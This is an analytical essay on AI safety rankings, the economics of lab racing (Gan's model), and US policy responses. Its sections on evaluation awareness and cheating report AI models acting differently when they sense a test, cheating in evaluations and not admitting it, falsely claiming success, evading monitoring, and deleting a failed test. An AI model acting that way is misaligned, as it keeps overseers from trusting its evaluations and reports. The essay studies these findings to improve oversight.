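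The value of a good rank also depends on what the ranking measures. On Gray Swan's chemical-weapons benchmark, a single attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 13% of the time with Astra and 44% with Neon. With a hundred attempts, those figures would rise to 76% for Astra and almost 100% for Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, and a lab can ban a user who keeps trying. But a ranking based on single attempts could reward a lab for stopping casual users while a patient attacker still gets through. FAR.AI's estimate of the cost of finding a reliable attack is more relevant to that attacker.

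The AI Safety Index relies on expert judgment, which is harder to game with a narrow fix. But experts see mainly what a company writes down, so a company can improve its grade with a better-written policy. A score that mainly rewards looking safe can be worse than no score, as in the two-lab example. A single overall grade also combines very different things. The reviewers in 2026 counted military contracts against several companies, so a company could offset weak research on controlling AI by turning down a defense deal.

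### When models recognize the test

An AI model can behave better when its instructions resemble a test, even if no one at the lab intended it to. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness."

The clearest recent example is a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026). It used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt opened with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior.

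| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model hardly reacted to hints of a test, while the newer one cut its cheating by four-fifths. A change of that size could reverse a ranking. A rival that always cheated 20% of the time would rank above Fable 5.2 when neither model had a hint of a test, and below it when both did. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a loophole, even though its cheating rate was close to zero on most of the honeypots in the same researcher's benchmark. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so it is a reason to test other models the same way, but it doesn't show how wrong published rankings are.

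Models from several labs can recognize safety tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that the Singapore firm Neo Research gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu a well-known test in which a fictional company threatens to shut the model down or change its goals. Within a few months, the share of cases in which Chinese models realized that the scenario was a test rose from almost zero to near the level of American models. Claude 4.5 Opus realized it in nearly 80% of cases. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently, but people who rank companies on safety can't assume that it behaves the same.

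Cheating can also distort tests of what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the tests, in which five OpenAI and Anthropic models had to find hidden strings of text by hacking into simulated systems. GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, more capable models did not cheat more, and the institute suspects that the differences come from how each developer trains its models. That makes cheating a good subject for a ranking, because labs can do something about it.

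The institute's staff review results by hand and believe no model has yet cheated without their noticing, but they expect that manual review may not keep up as models improve. A simpler precaution is for a ranking body to run the same task with and without signs that it is a test, and publish the difference. If the gap is large, the score under test conditions is a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

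Another remedy is to study ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI to write software. Agents made seriously false claims of success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Such records avoid the problem of staged tests, but they cover only the dangers that come up in everyday work. Safeguards against building weapons should be scored before anyone makes a real attempt.

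Labs are best placed to observe how people ordinarily use their models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior alongside the company's fixed tests. An outside ranking would need every lab to share the same records in the same form, and labs have commercial and privacy reasons to refuse.

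### When buyers ignore the result

Diners who choose a restaurant with a C grade risk their own health, but a company that buys a model with weak safeguards against bioweapons bears almost none of the risk, because the victims of an attack would mostly be strangers. The company might even prefer weaker safeguards if they mean fewer refusals. In this respect, AI safety rankings are more like KLD's environmental ratings than restaurant grades, and they depend on readers who care about harm to other people or have some reason to act as if they did.

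Buyers have more reason to look at a ranking of reward hacking, because a software company whose AI agent fakes its results pays for work it didn't get. Gray Swan's figures on cheating are more likely to affect sales than its figures on chemical weapons, so a lab could respond by reducing cheating and neglecting the chemical weapons risk. The example of a lab with visible and hidden safety led to the same split.

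There is little evidence yet of how buyers respond to any of the four rankings. In the transparency index, the four companies that sell only to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on questions about how they build their models. Four companies are too few to tell whether this is because business customers demand the information or because companies such as IBM, which scored 95, were more open to begin with.

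Buyers may also find the results hard to use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the index's scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs. A hospital choosing between two models learns little from a company-wide grade that includes governance and military contracts. Gray Swan instead publishes a separate report on each model, and FAR.AI expresses security as a price in dollars, which a buyer can understand without knowing how a jailbreak works. All four rankings place Musk's company or its model at or near the bottom, so a buyer who wanted to avoid the weakest safety record would not have to decide which ranking to trust.

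FAR.AI's most practical suggestion is that governments require its minimum standard when they buy AI. Officials would then have to apply the standard even if they didn't care about the ranking or read it. Such a rule would be closer to the compulsory cards in Los Angeles than to a voluntary index that labs and customers can both ignore.

Labs also face pressure that doesn't come from buyers, because researchers can report weaknesses to them directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that labs can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. In the fall of 2025, FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Opus 4 and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce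 the risk. Because private reports can lead to fixes, a study of rankings has to separate the effect of publishing a result from the effect of telling the lab.

### How to find out whether rankings raise safety spending

No study seems to have shown that a safety ranking raised any AI lab's safety spending. Even if the labs published regular figures, comparing spending before and after a ranking would not show that the ranking caused an increase, because accidents, new laws and more capable models can also lead labs to spend more over the same period.

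A randomized trial could avoid that problem. Suppose a ranking body tests the models of eight labs for 16 kinds of danger and privately sends each lab all of its results. It then draws eight of the 16 dangers at random, separately for each lab, and publishes only those results for a year. Since each lab knew all of its results, any difference in later progress between the published and unpublished dangers would come from publicity.

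At the end of the year, the body would test all 16 again with questions that no lab had seen. A lab that did better on the old questions but not on the new ones would have trained for the test. An auditor would also collect confidential figures on the compute and staff time that each lab gave to each danger, perhaps from the job logs that Dean and Larsen propose. The trial would cover 128 combinations of lab and danger, half of them published. If these were independent, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, which is about the size of the effect that racing had on the most promising protein structures. It could easily miss a smaller effect.

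This trial could show that publicity changes which dangers a lab works on, but not that it increases the lab's total spending on safety. A lab might improve its defenses against published dangers by taking staff from the unpublished ones. To measure the effect on total spending, the ranking body would have to compare whole labs, for instance by ranking four of the eight, chosen at random, a year before the other four. With so few labs, only a very consistent result would be convincing. There are 70 ways to choose four labs out of eight, so even if all four ranked labs raised their safety spending by more than any of the others, there would be a 1 in 70 chance of that happening by luck. If one unranked lab had a serious accident that year and responded as OpenAI did to the Hugging Face breach, the comparison might show nothing.

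## Whether new prizes would be enough without a rule that binds every lab

A safety ranking or a smaller first prize changes what labs gain from competing. But a lab may also hurry because most of the harm from an accident would fall on others, and that reason would remain even if first place were worth nothing.

In the two-lab example, suppose each lab's safety spending protects its rival as much as itself. Neither lab gains from protecting the other, so each still chooses 75 units of capability and 25 of safety. If they decided together, they would now choose 33 and 67, which means each would move 42 units from capability to safety. Abolishing the prize would move only 25, leaving each lab at 50 and 50. A score that counted safety 2.5 times as heavily as capability would move all 42, but someone would have to pick the right weight and measure safety accurately. A rule that binds both labs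 could set the split directly.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan quantifies the two causes with a model in which each lab has its own compute and its own risk of causing a catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research, puts 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and every lab, including the winner, also keeps a smaller amount.

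Speed is dangerous in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. Each month of safety research lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8%. A slower lab therefore reaches each stage knowing more, but it also spends longer there, which adds some risk. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V, which is how much the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) falls if the labs arrive a month later. When the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a V of 8% means that one more month would lower it to about 73%.

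Now consider a lab that is level with its rivals and could arrive a month earlier. With N labs, three things change:

- Its own research accounts for one Nth of the industry's danger, so hurrying costs the lab V/N of its expected payoff. Its rivals lose the same fraction of theirs, but the lab ignores that.
- It gets its profits a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
- Its odds against each rival improve by a factor of e^κ, where κ measures how strongly an early arrival affects who wins. If the prize makes up a share π of everything the labs stand to gain, this is worth κ(N−1)π/N.

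The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the two gains, V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

Under a common rule, all the labs speed up or slow down together. They then take the whole danger into account and, as in the two-lab example, the prize drops out of the condition, which becomes V = r.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half.

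| What a month of delay has to outweigh | Formula | Racing labs | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality | (N−1)r | 0.50% | 0 |
| Contest | κ(N−1)π | 7.5% | 0 |
| Total | | 8.25% | 0.25% |

A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger at least 33 times as much as would justify the delay under a common rule. The next table shows the results, and the duration in its third row comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

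| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest, but labs ignore the danger to one another | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even with a research share of 0.06%, the takeoff ends after 69 months, because Gan assumes that the labs' compute doubles every six months whatever they do. That multiplies it about 2,900-fold over the period. Investors might not buy so many chips for labs that did hardly any capability research, so the real delay could be much longer.

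The 0.50% figure also understates the hazard externality, because Gan counts only the harm that labs do to one another's profits and leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Like the joint choice in the two-lab example, the common rule in the table is the one that would be best for the labs, not necessarily for the public.

### Which cause does more

A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. But if each lab first takes into account all the danger it creates, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterward lowers it by only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the full reduction.

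The order matters because the two causes multiply. The racing hurdle of 8.25% is 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), where 2.5% is what a month's head start is worth to one lab. The factor of 3 is there because each lab counts only a third of the danger, so a month of delay must reduce total danger three times as much before the lab finds it worthwhile. The hurdle falls to 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, without the contest and to 2.75% without the externality. Most of the 7.5% in the contest's row of the table would disappear if labs counted all the danger they create, so neither 91% nor 39% is the contest's true share. Gan also reports the average of the two orders, 65%.

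These results would favor new prizes if anyone could remove the whole reward for arriving early. Halving either κ or π achieves much less, leaving the probability of catastrophe at 49%. A common rule that may delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year does about as well, at 47%.

These numbers rest on assumptions and aren't estimates of what real labs do. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research. Discounting and the hazard externality can't explain such fast research when the danger is that high, so Gan chose the value of κ that makes up the difference, and the contest's 7.5% is whatever those two causes leave unexplained. If real labs move fast because they underestimate the danger, this method would wrongly attribute their speed to the contest.

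The answer depends most on the assumed danger. If full speed carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, removing it second closes 20%, and the average is 44%. Abolishing the contest would then leave a risk of about 10%, compared with 4% under a common rule. If the probability is below about 12%, discounting and the externality are enough to make labs put half their compute into capability research, so a contest isn't needed to explain the race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5% to 10%, though a forecast for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general one. The people most worried about AI therefore have the most reason to want different prizes. If the danger is smaller, labs hurry mainly because they don't bear all of it, and a rule would help more than new prizes.

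### One careful lab, open findings and required safety spending

Suppose one of Gan's three labs slows down alone and the other two respond as suits them.

| Careful lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one lab slows down | Risk if a rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One lab's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. Rivals slow down somewhat because each now has a better chance at the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were smaller, they would respond to slight restraint by speeding up. In one hint from real events, Anthropic saw no need to slow down when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026. Labs in Gan's model also choose their pace only once, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch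 each other and slow down together.

In this model, complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would move all the labs forward, increasing the danger and bringing profits closer in the same proportion. A lab would therefore weigh the two as the industry as a whole would, and would stop its research where V = r.

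Real labs are far from this ideal. A delay of even a few weeks gives the lab that made a discovery a head start, and labs have reason to keep their best results private. Foreign competitors could also read the findings. In its July statement on open-weight models, Willison reports, Anthropic raised the related worry that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. Publishing findings is different from publishing weights, but both help rivals abroad.

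Required safety spending helps less than the two-lab example suggests. In that example, labs divide their resources only between safety and capability, so a minimum for safety takes resources from capability. Gan's labs can meet the minimum by cutting the resources they devote to customers instead.

| Required safety share | Capability research when labs race | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
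|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Labs speed up because the extra safety work makes speed less dangerous. The same happens if safety research becomes 25% more productive. The risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept their pace, but they go faster and it falls only to 66%, so they lose about a quarter of the gain. The model probably exaggerates this response. In the last row of the table, customers get no compute, and this doesn't hurt the labs because Gan's model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff. Real labs need that revenue to buy chips. Even so, multiplying safety spending by five removes less than a third of the risk if the labs are free to race.

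### What the labs have asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," in which they warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

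In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures a day later, including those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. According to a tally that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Employees of Elon Musk's xAI were missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and according to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

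The labs' position fits Gan's racing condition, in which each lab would gain from a common limit but lose by adopting it alone. The statement is weak evidence for the model, though, because a lab gives up almost nothing by promising to support future tools. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, complained that the statement understated the danger. Mowshowitz endorsed the statement but also argued that the labs underinvest in safety even by their own selfish standards. If that is right, the labs could do more for safety without waiting for a rule.

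Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models to airplanes, which must pass safety tests before they can carry passengers. Under the proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test any model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Such a rule would set a minimum level of safety for every lab at once, but it would not limit the speed of development. Amodei wrote that stricter measures might become necessary fairly soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes.

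### The White House Accord and the antitrust suit

The US government's main response so far is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of oversight:

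- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety.

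The companies agreed on deadlines in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee |

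No deadline says when the auditors must finish their work, and the promises are still voluntary.

Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast labs develop and each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Its audits could reduce the danger by improving safety work, but only within the limits shown in the table on required safety spending. The audits might also be useful later, because any limit on speed would need outsiders who can see what a lab is doing, and the Accord would put some in place.

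Labs that agree on a limit by themselves face a legal problem, because US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict their output, and an agreement to develop more slowly looks similar. In September, the lawmakers who wrote three state AI safety laws asked the labs to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Two weeks later, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the subscribers' claim that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement.

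Executives can favor the same policy in public without having agreed on anything, so the subscribers may find it hard to prove their case. But the suit could make labs more cautious about discussing a joint limit. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

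Existing antitrust law leaves labs some room to cooperate on standards. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that places qualifying joint work on standards under the "rule of reason," so courts weigh its benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Gan suggests treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. If Congress imposed the limit instead, the labs would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with one another.

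### Bills that would bind every lab

In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other outside groups also wrote that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards and that independent audits should be mandatory. The signers included FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute, so two groups that publish safety rankings also want legal requirements.

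By early December, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI but had passed none of them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Control over releases | Power to limit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government can block models and set binding standards | Yes |
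| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Companies need approval before every release of an advanced model | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models but sets no binding standards | No |

All three could weaken the incentive to race, because a lab gains less from finishing a dangerous model first if the government can stop it from reaching customers. But blocking releases does little about models that a lab uses only in its own research, which could become the most important ones if AI automates that research. The SAFE AI Act also covers internal use. It would let the government limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow or the resources it puts into development. The limit on resources is similar to Gan's common rule on research shares.

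The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Most of its measures, other than emergency orders to halt development, would start 18 months after it became law. In Gan's baseline, three racing labs complete the takeoff period in that time.

Narrower bills would help the government see or stop dangerous systems but would not set a common pace. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier," would have a federal center track how much AI research AI can do by itself. The Office of Rep. Lieu has promoted an AI Kill Switch Act that would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down. Congress has been slow even with bills that have support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer,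 but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

### Self-interest

Companies that ask for regulation may want rules that suit them. Felstead warns that early rules can entrench the large companies best able to comply and keep newcomers out. Smaller labs already have a similar complaint. In August, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

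Anthropic has drawn the sharpest criticism because it presents itself as the lab that puts safety first. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to block than it is today, and said that business interests seemed to have won out over safety. The Next Web reported that the draft would also have overridden some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough." OpenAI's June blueprint, which Khan (2026) analyzes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would likewise replace state laws with a federal framework. A single national standard is easier for companies to follow, but it also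 prevents states from setting stricter rules.

A lab in the lead has a competitive reason to support a common limit on speed. If every lab slows down equally, the leader keeps first place with less effort. Anthropic narrowly led at least one capability index in June and supplied almost half of the first signatures on "Pacing the Frontier." But it has also long attracted employees who worry about AI, which would explain the signatures just as well. Support from a lab that had fallen behind would be more convincing, because an equal limit would make it harder for that lab to catch up.

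A self-interested proposal can still be a good rule, so its terms matter more than its backers' motives. The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a law can spare newcomers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to report on its models and safety incidents. Annual audits would apply only to companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. But a small company with a dangerous model would also face less scrutiny.

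### Foreign rivals

An American law can't bind a lab in China. Gan doesn't model foreign labs, but the model's formulas give a rough idea of the size of the problem. If two of the three labs kept to the pace set by the common rule while the third still put 50% of its compute into capability research, the probability of catastrophe would be about 39% instead of 6%.

The lab outside the rule could also take the lead. If a Chinese lab were four months behind, the average lag of open-weight models, and kept its pace while American labs delayed by a year, it would end up eight months ahead. The Chinese lab might also slow down if it relies on copying the leaders, but a government that fears losing the lead can't count on that. Axios lists this fear among the main obstacles to a slowdown.

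Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to rivals, coordinate safety rules and make membership attractive enough for other countries to join. If the chip restrictions work, they lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety. But they could also make China less willing to accept a common limit, which would require some trust, as well as checks that both sides accept.

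Without such a limit, American labs that want to stay ahead can slow down only by as much as their lead. In Gan's baseline, cutting each lab's research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by about four months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 66%. Lowering the probability to 47% takes a year's delay, and American labs could delay that long and stay ahead only if their lead were three times as long or if their foreign rivals slowed down too.
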